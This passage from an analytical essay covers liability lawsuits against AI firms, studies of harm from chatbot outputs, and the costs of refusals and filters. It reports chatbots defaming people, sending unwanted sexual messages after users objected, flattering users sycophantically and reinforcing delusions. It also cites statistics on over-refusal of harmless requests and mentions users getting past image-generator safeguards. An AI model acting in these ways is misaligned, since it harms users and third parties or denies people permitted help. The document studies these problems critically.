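Garcia also sued Google. Winston & Strawn's *Is an AI Chatbot a Product* explains that Conway let her argue that Google was a "component part manufacturer" because it had allegedly contributed technology to the app and helped integrate its models into it. Garcia also alleged that Google employees had warned in 2021 that users might read too much meaning into such a model's text. Conway thought this could support an inference that Google knew the product was defective. Goldman points out that Conway could not yet consider anything the companies had since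 done about the warning.

Goldman fears that any developer could become liable for products that others build on its model. That would be too harsh on a developer that could not have known what a deployer planned, but Garcia alleged that Google was much more closely involved.

On negligence, Conway held that the companies had created a foreseeable risk by releasing the app and could control it. Her reasoning is close to the philosophers' reply to Matthias. She dismissed the claim that the companies had intentionally inflicted emotional distress, because she did not consider their alleged conduct outrageous.

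The companies agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the app was defective or had caused the death. Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in October. According to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *It's Time for Accountability* (2026), Disney was starting the bidding for a licence to Character.AI's technology at $20 million. The technology may therefore stay in use after the company that was sued over it is gone.

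### Walters and Starbuck

The defamation case *Walters v. OpenAI* began when a journalist, Frederick Riehl, asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit involving the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group. *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability* (Tedone, 2026) recounts that after several unsuccessful attempts, the chatbot invented an allegation of embezzlement against the radio host Mark Walters, who had nothing to do with the lawsuit. Walters sued OpenAI, and on 19 May 2025 a Georgia judge, Tracie Cason, ruled for the company on the evidence, without a trial.

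Haynes Boone's *Defamation in the AI Age* notes that Cason gave three independent reasons. The first was that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position could not have concluded that ChatGPT was stating actual facts. The second, reported in Mealey's *OpenAI Escapes Radio Host's Claim That ChatGPT Defamed Him* (2025), was that Walters was a public figure and could not show "actual malice", meaning knowing that a statement is false or recklessly disregarding whether it is true. The third was that he had no damages to recover.

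The first reason depends heavily on the reader. Riehl had seen the chatbot fail repeatedly, and the program came with warnings. Someone who read the same sentence in a confidently worded answer with no warning might reasonably believe it, so the ruling does not make chatbot companies immune to defamation claims.

The requirement of actual malice produces something like Matthias's gap. When a columnist accuses someone of embezzlement, a court can ask what the columnist knew. A company normally does not know that its chatbot has mentioned a particular person, and the chatbot's own "knowledge" does not count. A public figure will therefore struggle to win unless somebody had told the company about the falsehood or the company wanted it to appear. ChatGPT had still accused an innocent man of a crime, and if Kiener is right, OpenAI owed him an answer for that even though it owed him no money.

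The conservative activist Robby Starbuck alleges that Google wanted its chatbot to defame him. He says in his complaint that Bard, the predecessor of Gemini, falsely accused him of sexual assault and offered arguments for executing him. Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026) reports that Judge Meghan Adams of the Delaware Superior Court let the claim go ahead on 24 July 2026. Adams relied on ordinary defamation law and left the new questions about AI for later.

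Starbuck claims that Google deliberately biased the model against him, and he says he learned this from the chatbot. Adams called the theory sensational but would not reject it before seeing evidence. Chatbot output is poor evidence for such a claim, however, because a model that can produce false accusations of crime can also produce a false account of its developer's intentions. The court has not found that Google defamed him or intended to.

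### The Grok image cases

The lawsuits over Grok are the clearest test of how to divide responsibility between a company and its users, although they concern images rather than text. X, the social network, rolled out Grok's image generator in December 2025. Within weeks, it drew an international outcry over sexualised images of real people, including teenagers, who had not consented.

Stanciuc (2026) reports in *xAI's first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible* that xAI sued Terry Harwood, a South Carolina man, in July 2026. The suit accuses him of breaking the company's terms by making child sexual abuse material with Grok, and alleges that he engineered prompts to defeat the safeguards. Police had arrested him earlier in the year on charges of sexually exploiting minors. The suit is thought to be the first by an AI company against a user over what its own system produced.

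Other people blame xAI. A High Court claim in London tests whether the developer must answer for what its users make, and three Tennessee teenagers filed a class action in March 2026. On 23 November the attorneys general of Virginia and Oregon sued SpaceX, which now owns both X and the Grok business. *Two States File Lawsuits Against X and SpaceX Over Sexualized Images* (Barmann, 2026) quotes Virginia's allegation that weak safeguards "were not a failure but a feature". The state says the companies removed standard protections and marketed a "spicy mode" to attract users to a lagging product. It seeks $2,500 for each wilful violation of its consumer protection law. The company calls such images abhorrent and says people who try to create them should be prosecuted.

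These are allegations, and some on each side could be true. If Harwood did what xAI says, he is plainly to blame, like the man who spent an evening getting his tirade. If Virginia is right, the company is closer to the deployer of the abusive fitness coach, because it expected the images, stood to gain from them and could have made them much harder to produce. A user's guilt does not reduce the company's, because blame is not a fixed amount to be divided between them. How hard Harwood had to work to get the images would be useful evidence about xAI's safeguards, but not about his intentions.

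The people in the pictures had no control over any of this. Yet xAI's suit seeks damages for the company, because Harwood allegedly broke its terms. If xAI won, it would establish that he had wronged the company, which is a small part of what was wrong with his alleged conduct.

### State lawsuits and a duty of care

State attorneys general also sued OpenAI in October 2026. A state can avoid some of the difficulties in the other cases by suing over what a company told the public. Barmann reports, for example, that Virginia's attorney general accuses X and xAI of repeatedly telling consumers they were protected from abuses when they were not. A court could judge that claim without deciding whether the companies or their users made the images.

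But this deals with the harm indirectly. A company that advertised a dangerous chatbot as dangerous would have deceived nobody, and could still be very much to blame for releasing it.

A woman alleges in a private suit against OpenAI that ChatGPT encouraged the gunman who carried out the shooting at Florida State University in April 2025. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports the company's defence that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone. How strong that defence is morally depends on what he typed and whether OpenAI had reasonable means of noticing it.

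Bhardwaj (2026), in *AI companies don't want to be legally responsible for their chatbots*, wants American courts to hold the companies accountable. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, would rather Congress acted first by giving developers and deployers a duty of care toward children. Both would have to take precautions against reasonably foreseeable harm, test their products for risks to minors and publish the results. No federal law specifically requires such tests. Negligence law can already impose a duty of care, as Conway's order shows, but usually only after someone has been hurt and has sued.

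Americans for Responsible Innovation points to ChatGPT for Teens, which the nonprofit Common Sense Media rated an "unacceptable risk" in October 2026. In conversations about suicide and eating disorders, the chatbot had failed to reliably direct teenagers in crisis to a hotline or a professional. The group believes a legal duty would probably have led OpenAI to find the problem before launch. That is a guess, since OpenAI had already strengthened this version's safeguards and still fell short. But a duty to publish test results would have let parents see the failures sooner.

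Under a duty of care, liability follows moral blame fairly closely, because a company that took reasonable precautions has a defence. Strict product liability doesn't depend on blame, and can make a careful company pay for a defect it had no reason to expect. The better argument for strict liability is that the company profits from the product and can spread the cost of accidents across all its customers. Neither rule would do much for the woman who asked for help with her cover letter. Although she has a good moral complaint, she probably has no legal case if the slur caused her no injury that a court recognises.

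## What is known about the harm such outputs do

A woman who asks a chatbot for help with a cover letter and gets a slur has reason to be upset, but researchers have hardly studied how much such replies hurt or for how long. They know more about chatbots that flatter people, perhaps because it is easier to recruit volunteers to be complimented than to be abused. The main evidence on unwanted sexual messages is complaints.

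### Unwanted sexual messages

For *AI-induced sexual harassment*, Namvarpour and colleagues collected 154,315 English reviews of Replika posted on the Google Play Store between September 2017 and October 2023. They dropped the shortest and longest reviews and kept the 35,105 that a program classed as negative. A language model identified 1,040 of these as complaints of sexual harassment by the chatbot. Human readers rejected 240 as mistakes, leaving 800.

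In 177 of the 800 reviews, the chatbot had carried on after the user objected. Unwanted photos that it had sent or asked for came up in 106. In 93, users described what looked like a sales technique, in which the chatbot started a sexual conversation and the app then asked for a subscription to continue it. The app's controls had failed in 85. One user had picked the "brother" setting to prevent advances but still received them. Twenty-one reviewers said they were minors. A review could count under several headings, and 317 gave too little detail to classify. Reviewers wrote of disgust and discomfort, and some reported panic attacks or said that the app had traumatised them.

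The complaints make up 2.3 percent of the negative reviews, but this doesn't show what share of users the chatbot harassed. Replika had more than 10 million registered users by October 2024. Most people never review an app, and those who do are often annoyed. A review may describe anything from a single message to months of them. The search also missed any harassment that users mentioned in long reviews or in otherwise positive ones. To find the real rate, someone would have to survey a random sample of users or examine the company's logs.

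The monthly share of Replika reviews complaining of unwanted messages peaked at 2.97 percent in December 2022, when the chatbot's male avatars gained the ability to send erotic selfies. Complaints fell after Italy's data protection authority intervened and the company restricted sexual features. This timing suggests that the company's decisions caused many of the unwanted messages, although press coverage of the chatbot's behaviour around that time may have affected who wrote reviews.

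Counting explicit messages would not measure harassment, because many users want them. In *Caught in a Mafia Romance*, Kieserman, Mai and colleagues (2026) analysed 2,078 posts from Reddit forums for Character.AI users. Some complained that the chatbots were too sexual and others that they were not sexual enough. The researchers also examined 2,468 descriptions that users had written to create characters. Many of the romantic ones deliberately included violence or put the user in a weaker position, for example as the character's assistant. A threatening message from such a character may frighten some users even though others asked for it.

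### Agreement with the user

Researchers call a chatbot sycophantic when it takes its user's side in everything. Sycophancy rarely offends the user, but the worry is that people who hear only agreement will treat others worse. OpenAI withdrew an update to ChatGPT in 2025 because it was sycophantic.

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested the effects of sycophantic AI with two experiments in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, and added a third in the version published in *Science* in 2026. They first found that 11 models approved of users' actions 49 percent more often than people did, using human answers from popular Reddit comments and newspaper-style advice columns. The models also responded to 2,000 Reddit posts about quarrels in which other readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong, and on average sided with the writer in 51 percent of cases.

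In the first two experiments, participants imagined themselves in one of these quarrels and read a reply that either approved or disapproved of their behaviour. In the third, they spent eight turns discussing a real quarrel of their own with a chatbot. All participants then rated, on seven-point scales, how right they thought they were and how willing they were to apologise or otherwise repair things. The table shows how much difference approval made to these ratings.

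| Experiment | Participants | Feeling in the right | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined quarrel, with a warm or a neutral tone | 804 | +2.07 | −1.34 |
| Imagined quarrel, with the reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | +1.55 | −1.04 |
| Real quarrel, discussed live | 800 | +1.03 | −0.49 |

Neither the tone of a reply nor whether it was labelled as AI-written changed these effects much. People trusted a reply less when they thought an AI had written it, but it influenced them just as strongly. Participants also wrote to the other person in the quarrel. Of those who had received disapproving replies, 75 percent apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50 percent of those who had received approving ones. Participants still rated the flattering replies as better and said they were more likely to come back for advice.

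The experiments show clearly that what a chatbot says about a quarrel affects how people feel about it straight afterwards. They are less clear about whether flattery does damage, because the live experiment compared a flattering chatbot with one instructed to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". Some of the difference may therefore come from people giving in to a harsh critic. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral chatbot, and explain that users often took neutral replies as approval.

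In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) did build a neutral chatbot, by having a second program strip the approving language from its replies. In one experiment, 1,099 people each had a single conversation. Those who discussed a conflict with the flattering chatbot blamed the other person no more than those who used the neutral one, and were no worse at seeing the other side. Blame is not the same as willingness to apologise, so this doesn't refute Cheng and colleagues, but it makes their comparison with a harsh critic look more important to their result.

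Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, compared the decisions people made with and without a chatbot. They gave 1,500 participants ten tasks each from a set of 30, such as investing money or deciding how much to share with a stranger. Participants first said which way they were leaning. Some then decided alone, some talked to an ordinary chatbot, and others talked to one told to flatter them more. If flattery pushes people further in the direction they already favour, the choices of generous and stingy participants should differ more after a chat than they would have without one.

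People who talked to the ordinary chatbot ended up closer together than people who decided alone, by 0.22 standard deviations averaged over all tasks, although the chatbot gave 63 percent more arguments for the user's leaning than against it. Of 249 researchers asked beforehand, 82 percent predicted the opposite. Making the chatbot more flattering weakened the effect but did not push people further apart than if they had decided alone. Conlon and Schwardmann's explanation is that users expect some flattery, discount it and still learn from the rest of the reply. In tasks with a correct answer, talking to the ordinary chatbot made people slightly more accurate.

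These results are compatible with those of Cheng and colleagues, since flattering advice can be worse than critical advice and still better than none. But I hesitate to apply them to quarrels. A chatbot can point out something an investor has overlooked, but in a quarrel it has only one person's account and can't get the other's. Conlon and Schwardmann found no difference between moral and other tasks, which counts somewhat against this doubt, but sharing money with an anonymous stranger is very different from apologising to a sister.

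Market pressure may not make chatbots more flattering. Conlon and Schwardmann sent their opening messages to 102 other models and found no trend toward more flattery over time, and their participants liked the extra-flattering chatbot less. But when Ibrahim and colleagues offered 500 people a choice between a flattering, a neutral and a challenging chatbot, 55 percent chose the flattering one. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), participants gave an ordinary chatbot an average trust rating of 4.26 and a deliberately objective one 3.73. Their trust in chatbots built to flatter did not differ significantly from their trust in the ordinary one. People seem to like roughly the amount of flattery they already get and to dislike losing it.

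Warnings don't seem to help much. For *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), researchers recruited 2,800 people to discuss a dispute with a flattering chatbot. Some saw a banner warning that the chatbot was sycophantic, and others saw a longer one that also described the harms. The researchers found that the labels changed what people thought of the chatbot but not how it affected them.

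### Longer use and vulnerable users

Most of these experiments lasted less than an hour, but Ibrahim and colleagues also ran a three-week one, in which 1,364 Americans had either 12 conversations with a chatbot or none. The researchers chose topics in which the user was considering something unwise, such as neglecting sleep or ending a friendship, so that flattery could do damage. At the end, people with the flattering chatbot rated their satisfaction with their social lives at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for people with the neutral one, though they spent as much time with others and felt no less understood by them. The effect is small and social satisfaction was an exploratory measure, so someone should repeat the experiment before anyone relies on the result.

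*AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 625 active ChatGPT users gave up AI assistants for either two weeks or a single day. Those who stopped for two weeks became slightly less lonely and saw more people in person. But 84 percent of participants mostly used AI for productivity, and some said they had asked other people for help instead. The likely cause is the time spent with a chatbot, whatever it says, so polite replies would not solve the problem. Still, a similar experiment with companion apps would be a good test of whether those apps leave their users worse off.

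Averages can also hide serious harm to a few people. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Huge Study of Chats Between Delusional Users and AI Finds Alarming Patterns*, reports on an analysis of delusional users' conversations, which found that chatbots frequently reinforced their beliefs, including dangerous ones. Such records can't show how the same people would have fared without the chatbot. Some might have found encouragement on a forum, or become just as ill alone. It would be unethical to settle the question by assigning delusional people to a chatbot that agrees with them.

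### Hateful text

Very few experiments expose people to hateful text from a machine. The closest is a study of red-teaming, in which people try to draw bad outputs from a model so that developers can find its faults. For *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping*, Kim, Lim and colleagues (2026) recruited 20 people who had attended universities outside Seoul, which many South Koreans look down on. The participants spent about two hours trying to get chatbots to insult people like themselves, and filled in psychological questionnaires before and after. They suffered stress and thought worse of their own group afterwards, but some also felt empowered because they were helping to protect others from such insults.

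The study had no comparison group, so some of the stress may have come from the work itself. The researchers also excluded applicants with signs of trauma, who might have reacted more strongly. And the participants knew an insult was coming because they were trying to provoke one, whereas someone insulted while asking for careers advice has no warning and no sense of doing something useful.

*Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (2022) includes a less worrying result from paid workers who tried to make a chatbot break its rules. They reported in 12 of 533 surveys that the task had affected their well-being more than similar work. Workers who only read and rated the conversations reported this in 13 of 209. They could skip tasks, though, and many of the conversations contained nothing hateful. People who find abuse especially painful are also unlikely to take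 such a job or stay in it.

Researchers have studied hate speech by people more than hate speech by chatbots. *Exposure to hate speech deteriorates neurocognitive mechanisms of the ability to understand others' pain* reports an experiment in which participants were less able to take another person's perspective after reading hate speech, even if that person belonged to their own group. *Exposure to hate in online and traditional media*, a systematic review, cites evidence that bystanders who often see hateful content become desensitised and intervene less. If hateful chatbot outputs have the same effects, they could harm people other than their targets.

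There are reasons to doubt that abuse from a chatbot harms people as abuse from a person does. A hateful post by a neighbour is evidence that the neighbour hates you, and perhaps that you are in danger, while a slur from a chatbot shows only that a company's product is faulty. Human abuse may also come from many people at once and in front of an audience. But Cheng and colleagues found that flattery worked equally well whether people thought it came from a human or a machine, so knowing the source may protect readers less than one would expect. Kim and colleagues cite experiments in which people made more stereotyped judgements after using a biased AI system. A polite stereotype from a chatbot that people trust could therefore spread prejudice more than an obvious slur.

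In *Citizen preferences for online hate speech regulation*, participants read hateful posts and judged whether the posts should stay online. The researchers point out that acting as judges rather than targets may have changed how participants reacted. In a better test for chatbots, people would use one for an ordinary task, and the experimenters would randomly vary whether it inserted a mild insult about the user's group. An ethics board might allow that if the experimenters explained everything immediately afterwards.

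### What an argument for withholding a model needs

Waldron and Langton think that degrading speech can wrong people even if it has no measurable effects, and nothing in these studies counts against that. But anyone who wants to withhold a model because of the harm it does has to show three things:

1. People would be worse off than if they had used whatever they would have turned to instead.
2. The outputs cause the harm, and the users would not have been in the same state anyway.
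3. The harm outweighs the model's benefits.

The case for added harm is easiest to make for unwanted sexual messages, because someone who opens an app to talk to a "brother" would probably not have had a sexual advance from anyone else that evening. Whether hateful text adds harm depends on the reader. Visitors to /pol/ would have read abuse even without Kilcher's bots, but the woman with the cover letter would not otherwise have seen any. Nobody has yet shown that flattery adds harm in the comparison that matters most, between discussing a quarrel with a chatbot and discussing it with a friend or with nobody. Friends often take our side too, probably more often than the Reddit users Cheng and colleagues compared the models with.

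The evidence of causation is much stronger for flattery. Researchers assigned people to chatbots at random, so the users' personalities or moods can't explain the differences between groups. The Replika reviews are weaker evidence, since nobody can check what a reviewer had typed beforehand, but complaints rose and fell as the company changed its features, which makes it hard to blame the users for most of them. For machine-written hate, the evidence of causation comes mainly from studies of hate speech written by people. The evidence is weakest for delusions, though a user's existing illness is not a sufficient defence for the company, because an illness and a chatbot's replies can both contribute to a crisis. The replies made things worse if the person would have been safer with different ones.

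None of this research shows that the harm from a general-purpose chatbot outweighs its benefits. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) found that about 9 percent of the online discussions studied expressed serious concern that flattery could validate harmful thoughts or bad decisions, but that other users valued it as emotional support. Unwanted sexual advances have almost no benefit, which is a reason to remove them, as Replika's makers partly did, but not to withhold the whole model. The case for withholding a model is stronger when its developer can't separate the harmful outputs from the useful ones, or when little of what it produces is useful, as with GPT-4chan, though nobody measured the harm GPT-4chan did.

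The studies are also too small to rule out rare but severe harm. Suppose a flattering chatbot seriously worsened the mental illness of one user in 100,000. An experiment with 1,000 people would have about a 1 percent chance of including such a user, but a chatbot with a billion users would harm 10,000 of them. Harm on that scale might justify withholding a model until its developer had fixed it. The companies are in the best position to look for such harm, because they have the conversations and know when they changed the model.

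## What refusals and filters cost

Instead of withholding a model, a developer can train it to refuse some requests or add a filter that blocks them. Both methods sometimes stop requests that the content rules allow, which researchers call over-refusal. For example, a nurse who asks about overdoses may be refused an answer she needs, even if the refusal does her no great harm.

### How a threshold works

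A typical filter estimates how likely a request is to be abusive and blocks it if the estimate exceeds a threshold. Some harmless requests score as high as some abusive ones. For example, "How do I kill a Python process?" is about software but shares most of its words with a question about murder. Lowering the threshold therefore catches more abuse but also blocks more harmless requests, and raising it does the opposite. To catch more abuse while blocking fewer harmless requests, the developer needs a filter that distinguishes better between the two.

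A filter with a low error rate can still be wrong most of the times it blocks a request. Suppose a chatbot receives 1,000,000 requests, of which 5,000 are abusive, and its filter blocks 95 percent of the abusive requests and 2 percent of the harmless ones. The filter correctly blocks 4,750 requests and misses 250, but it also blocks 19,900 harmless ones. About four in five of the blocked requests are harmless, because harmless requests outnumber abusive ones by 199 to one.

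The table shows what happens if one thing changes at a time.

| Situation | Right refusals | Wrong refusals | Share of refusals that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original case | 4,750 | 19,900 | 81% |
| Filter catches 99% of abuse | 4,950 | 19,900 | 80% |
| Filter wrongly blocks only 0.2% | 4,750 | 1,990 | 30% |
| 50,000 requests are abusive | 47,500 | 19,000 | 29% |

Blocking fewer harmless requests greatly reduces the share of refusals that are mistaken, while catching more of the abuse hardly changes it. If a fraction p of requests is abusive, and the filter catches a fraction c of those and wrongly blocks a fraction f of the rest, the share of refusals that are right is pc / (pc + (1 − p)f). In the original case, f would have to fall below about 0.48 percent for most refusals to be right.

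The same filter therefore looks much better where abuse is common, but a user with a harmless request has the same 2 percent chance of being refused there as where abuse is rare.

### Word lists

The crudest filters only look for banned words. *From Guard Rails to Epic Fails* (Veale, 2024) describes WordFilter, which the programmer Darius Kazemi made for Twitter bots. It blocks any text that contains a listed word, even inside a longer one, so it blocks "homology", "snigger" and the name of the English town Scunthorpe. Kazemi left ordinary swear words off the list because he wanted to prevent accidental hate speech, not bad taste. A bot could therefore still insult an ethnic group by combining the group's name with a swear word.

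Companies with a brand to protect may ban far more. In 2016 Coca-Cola offered an app that let people add their own text to animated images, a year after users tricked its Twitter bot into posting parts of *Mein Kampf*. The writer Ian Bogost ran an English dictionary through the app and found that it rejected "capitalism", "igloo" and "taco". Few of the banned words were offensive alone, but people could have used many of them in a racist insult or an attack on the company.

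Veale thinks that any chatbot like Tay should have a list of blocked words, since even a naive list would have caught Tay's racial slurs. That is reasonable for a handful of slurs that have almost no innocent use. But as the list grows, it blocks more harmless text, and people who know what is on it can get around it with spellings such as "v1agra".

### Testing for over-refusal

Language models can make similar mistakes without a list. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) contains 250 safe questions that resemble unsafe ones, such as how to gut a fish or build a weapon in the video game Minecraft. It also includes 200 unsafe questions, mostly made by changing a few words in the safe ones, because a chatbot that answered everything would otherwise get a perfect score.

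Meta's Llama 2 refused 38 percent of the safe questions outright and partly refused another 22 percent. It would not explain how to kill someone in the game Call of Duty, although it recognised the question was about a game. It refused 14 percent outright without its original system prompt. GPT-4 refused 6 percent, mostly questions about the private details of fictional characters, such as James Bond's social security number. A model from the French company Mistral refused almost none of the safe questions, but it complied with even the most unsafe questions. Röttger and colleagues concluded that over-refusing models react too strongly to particular words.

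Newer models soon did well on XSTest. *OR-Bench* (Cui, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) introduced a much larger test, for which one language model wrote toxic requests and then rewrote them as harmless ones that still looked suspicious. Three other models voted on which of the results were really harmless, leaving 80,000 prompts. The test also has a subset of about 1,000 hard prompts, each refused by at least three leading models. Claude 3 Opus refused 91 percent of these, and the later Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 44 percent. These rates greatly exaggerate how often ordinary users met refusals, because the prompts were selected for having been refused.

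Across 32 tested models, those that refused more toxic requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones, with a rank correlation of 0.89. Successive versions of GPT-3.5 went from refusing 57 percent of the hard but harmless prompts to refusing 13 percent, but the last version also refused only 62 percent of the toxic ones. That looks more like a higher threshold for refusing than better judgement about which prompts are toxic.

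A later audit, *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026), found almost no such relationship across 21 open-weight models, including several older ones such as Llama 2. On OR-Bench, the correlation between wrongly refusing harmless requests and complying with harmful ones was −0.03. Some models did badly on both. Airavata, a small Indian model, refused 41 percent of the harmless prompts and still complied with 12 percent of the toxic ones. A small Qwen model had error rates below 1 percent on both. DeepSeek-R1-7B hardly ever refused a harmless prompt, but complied with 30 percent of the toxic ones.

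These findings are compatible with a trade-off. Changing any one filter's threshold still reduces one kind of error while increasing the other, but some models distinguish abuse from harmless text better than others, and those differences can hide the trade-off when researchers compare many models. The two studies also tested different models, and Cui and colleagues calculated their correlation on the hard prompts.

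Wrong refusals are easier to count than missed abuse. Al Hasan and Biswas had two language models grade every reply. The two graders' over-refusal rates for the tested models were almost perfectly correlated (0.99), but their harmful-compliance rates were much less correlated (0.36) because the graders disagreed about replies that mixed warnings with some help. A company that relies on one grader may therefore have a fairly good estimate of its over-refusal rate but a poor estimate of how much abuse it misses.

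### Current rates

Over-refusal has become rare in some of the newest models, at least on their developers' own tests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, published in September, gives results in seven languages for harmful requests and for harmless requests on sensitive subjects. Anthropic tested each model alone and then with the system prompt it uses on its website.

| Model | Harmful requests handled safely, alone | With system prompt | Harmless requests refused, alone | With system prompt |
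|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 94.67% | 99.53% | 0% | 0.34% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 96.34% | 98.54% | 0.09% | 0.47% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.67% | 99.20% | 0.59% | 1.54% |

The system prompt works much like a lower threshold. With it, Fable 5.1's unsafe replies fell from about 5 percent to 0.5 percent, while its wrong refusals rose from none to about one in 300. That is a very good trade-off if the test requests resemble real ones.

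However, Anthropic ran these tests without the separate filters it adds for the public, so users may meet more refusals than the table suggests. When it launched the earlier Fable 5 in June, Anthropic said that it had set the filters cautiously and that they sometimes caught harmless requests, but were triggered in fewer than 5 percent of sessions. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August the company cut the model's biology blocks by about 85 percent to reduce such mistakes, while still barring work in areas such as virology and toxicology. The size of the cut suggests that the original filters had stopped a lot of ordinary biology, though we can't tell from it how many of the blocks were mistakes.

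The trade-off can also appear within a single subject. On coding tests related to cybersecurity, Anthropic found that Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than its predecessor but also refused harmless ones more often. Researchers can reduce over-refusal, for example by training a model on contrasting examples or adjusting its internal activity, but they don't fully understand it. *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* (2026) points out that existing methods hardly explain why models trained on correctly labelled examples still reject harmless requests.

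### Safe completions

A chatbot can often do something more useful than either comply or refuse. OpenAI used to train its models to comply if the user's intent seemed innocent and refuse if it seemed malicious. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) show how easily rewording a request could change the response. They asked o3, one of the company's models, about the battery and wiring needed to ignite a firework composition from a distance. It answered in full when they phrased the question as a dry technical problem, but refused when they asked for the same information starting with "Tell me how".

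For GPT-5, OpenAI trained the model to judge its own reply instead. It first learned to choose between a full answer, a general answer without the dangerous details, and a refusal that gives a reason and suggests alternatives. Further training then rewarded each reply according to the formula

r = h × s

where h is how helpful the reply is and s is how safe it is, both between 0 and 1. Helpfulness includes indirect help, such as referring someone to a licensed professional. For example, complete instructions for a bomb might score h = 1 but s = 0, so they earn nothing. A bare refusal might score h = 0.1 and s = 1, earning 0.1. A general explanation that scores h = 0.6 and s = 1 earns 0.6, so the training favours it.

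OpenAI changed its content rules on crime from prohibiting anything too much like advice to prohibiting replies that would make a crime materially easier. The chatbot is now allowed to describe car thieves' methods in broad terms. It should still refuse users who announce a plan to blow up a building, even if the information they request is harmless.

Yuan and colleagues tested the method by comparing two versions of a model that differed only in their safety training. They used about 9,000 requests from ChatGPT users on sensitive subjects, and another model graded the replies. The version trained on safe completions was safer when the user's intent was unclear and about as safe otherwise, though it did slightly worse on malicious requests about crime. Its unsafe replies also tended to be less dangerous. GPT-5 was safer than o3 by 9 percentage points on unclear requests and 10 on malicious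 ones, but those models differed in many ways besides safety training.

The new version also scored more than a point higher for helpfulness on malicious requests, on a scale from 1 to 4. Part of that gain comes from the scale itself, on which a bare refusal scored 1 and a reply with safety advice scored 2. Human ratings are better evidence. Reviewers compared the two versions' replies to 2,000 requests about illegal or dangerous behaviour, without seeing OpenAI's rules. They judged 90 percent of the new version's replies safe, against 87 percent for the version trained to refuse. They found the new version more helpful in 53 percent of comparisons and less helpful in 30 percent.

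Safe completions work best when only the details are dangerous. A chatbot can explain how explosives work without giving quantities, but it can't write a racist joke in general terms. It can offer a different joke, which the user may regard as a polite refusal.

It can also be hard to decide where a partial answer should stop. In one of Anthropic's tests, Fable 5.1 declined to name an injection dose but explained in detail how to make an injection safer. Anthropic used strict grading and marked many replies like this as failures, even when they discouraged drug use. Someone who thinks drug users should have safety advice would count some of these replies as successes.

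### Who bears the cost

Refusals often protect one group of people and inconvenience another. Bergman and colleagues ask developers to consider both groups, along with lost benefits such as the general medical advice that public health websites already give. A shopkeeper who asks about common shoplifting methods may lose useful advice because a thief might ask the same question. Programmers who defend computer systems have a similar complaint about filters. Fable 5.1's filters blocked much less of their work than Fable 5's did, but still more than Opus 5's.

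Chatbots wrongly refuse some groups more often because of what those groups write about. A filter meant to protect Jewish people, for example, can stop them from talking about themselves. Al Hasan and Biswas found that Llama 3.1 8B refused 16 percent of harmless prompts that mentioned Jewish people and 12 percent of those that mentioned Latino people, compared with 9 percent of all harmless prompts in the dataset. An earlier Llama model refused to engage with someone who wrote that they were proud to be Jewish, because its reply might seem discriminatory.

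More refusals do not always mean more protection. Airavata complied with 9 percent of hateful prompts about people with mental disabilities, the highest rate for any group and model in Al Hasan and Biswas's study. They suspect that safety training concentrates on the best-known targets of hatred, but they could not check the training data.

Filters may also disadvantage people because of how they write. Bergman and colleagues cite evidence, including a 2019 study by Sap and colleagues, that programs for detecting toxic text can learn to associate African American English with toxicity. A chatbot that relies on such a program may block a harmless message in that dialect but allow the same message in standard English. Possible remedies include relabelling the training examples and pointing out the dialect to raters before they label a text. The 2026 audit shows that some models still over-refuse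 when a prompt mentions certain groups, but it did not compare dialects, so it doesn't show whether the dialect bias persists.

A restriction can also take away something users already had. In 2023 Replika's makers removed erotic roleplay from the app. Complaints fell, which was a gain for users who had wanted a friend or a brother, but users who had wanted the roleplay lost part of what they regarded as a relationship.

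Angry Reddit posts about filters suggest that such losses can hurt people, though they don't show how many felt that way. Tests such as XSTest don't measure this harm, because they use isolated questions and have no earlier conversations to compare the replies with. Replika's makers could have avoided some of the harm by keeping the roleplay for adults who asked for it and stopping the chatbot from starting it. That would have dealt with the unwanted advances, though not with every worry about companion apps.

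### How bad is a miss?

The calculations so far are based only on the number of mistakes, not their severity. Defenders of strict filters can fairly reply that a harmful request the filter misses may lead to a threat or a suicide, while a wrong refusal usually wastes a minute. On this view, a filter may be acceptable even if four in five of its refusals are wrong.

Suppose the developer of the filter in the first example can choose between four thresholds. The next table compares them when a miss counts as much as one wrong refusal and when it counts as much as fifty.

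| Abuse caught | Harmless requests blocked | Misses | Wrong refusals | Total cost, equal weights | Total cost, one miss = 50 wrong refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 10% | 50 | 99,500 | 99,550 | 102,000 |
| 95% | 2% | 250 | 19,900 | 20,150 | 32,400 |
| 80% | 0.5% | 1,000 | 4,975 | 5,975 | 54,975 |
| 60% | 0.1% | 2,000 | 995 | **2,995** | 100,995 |

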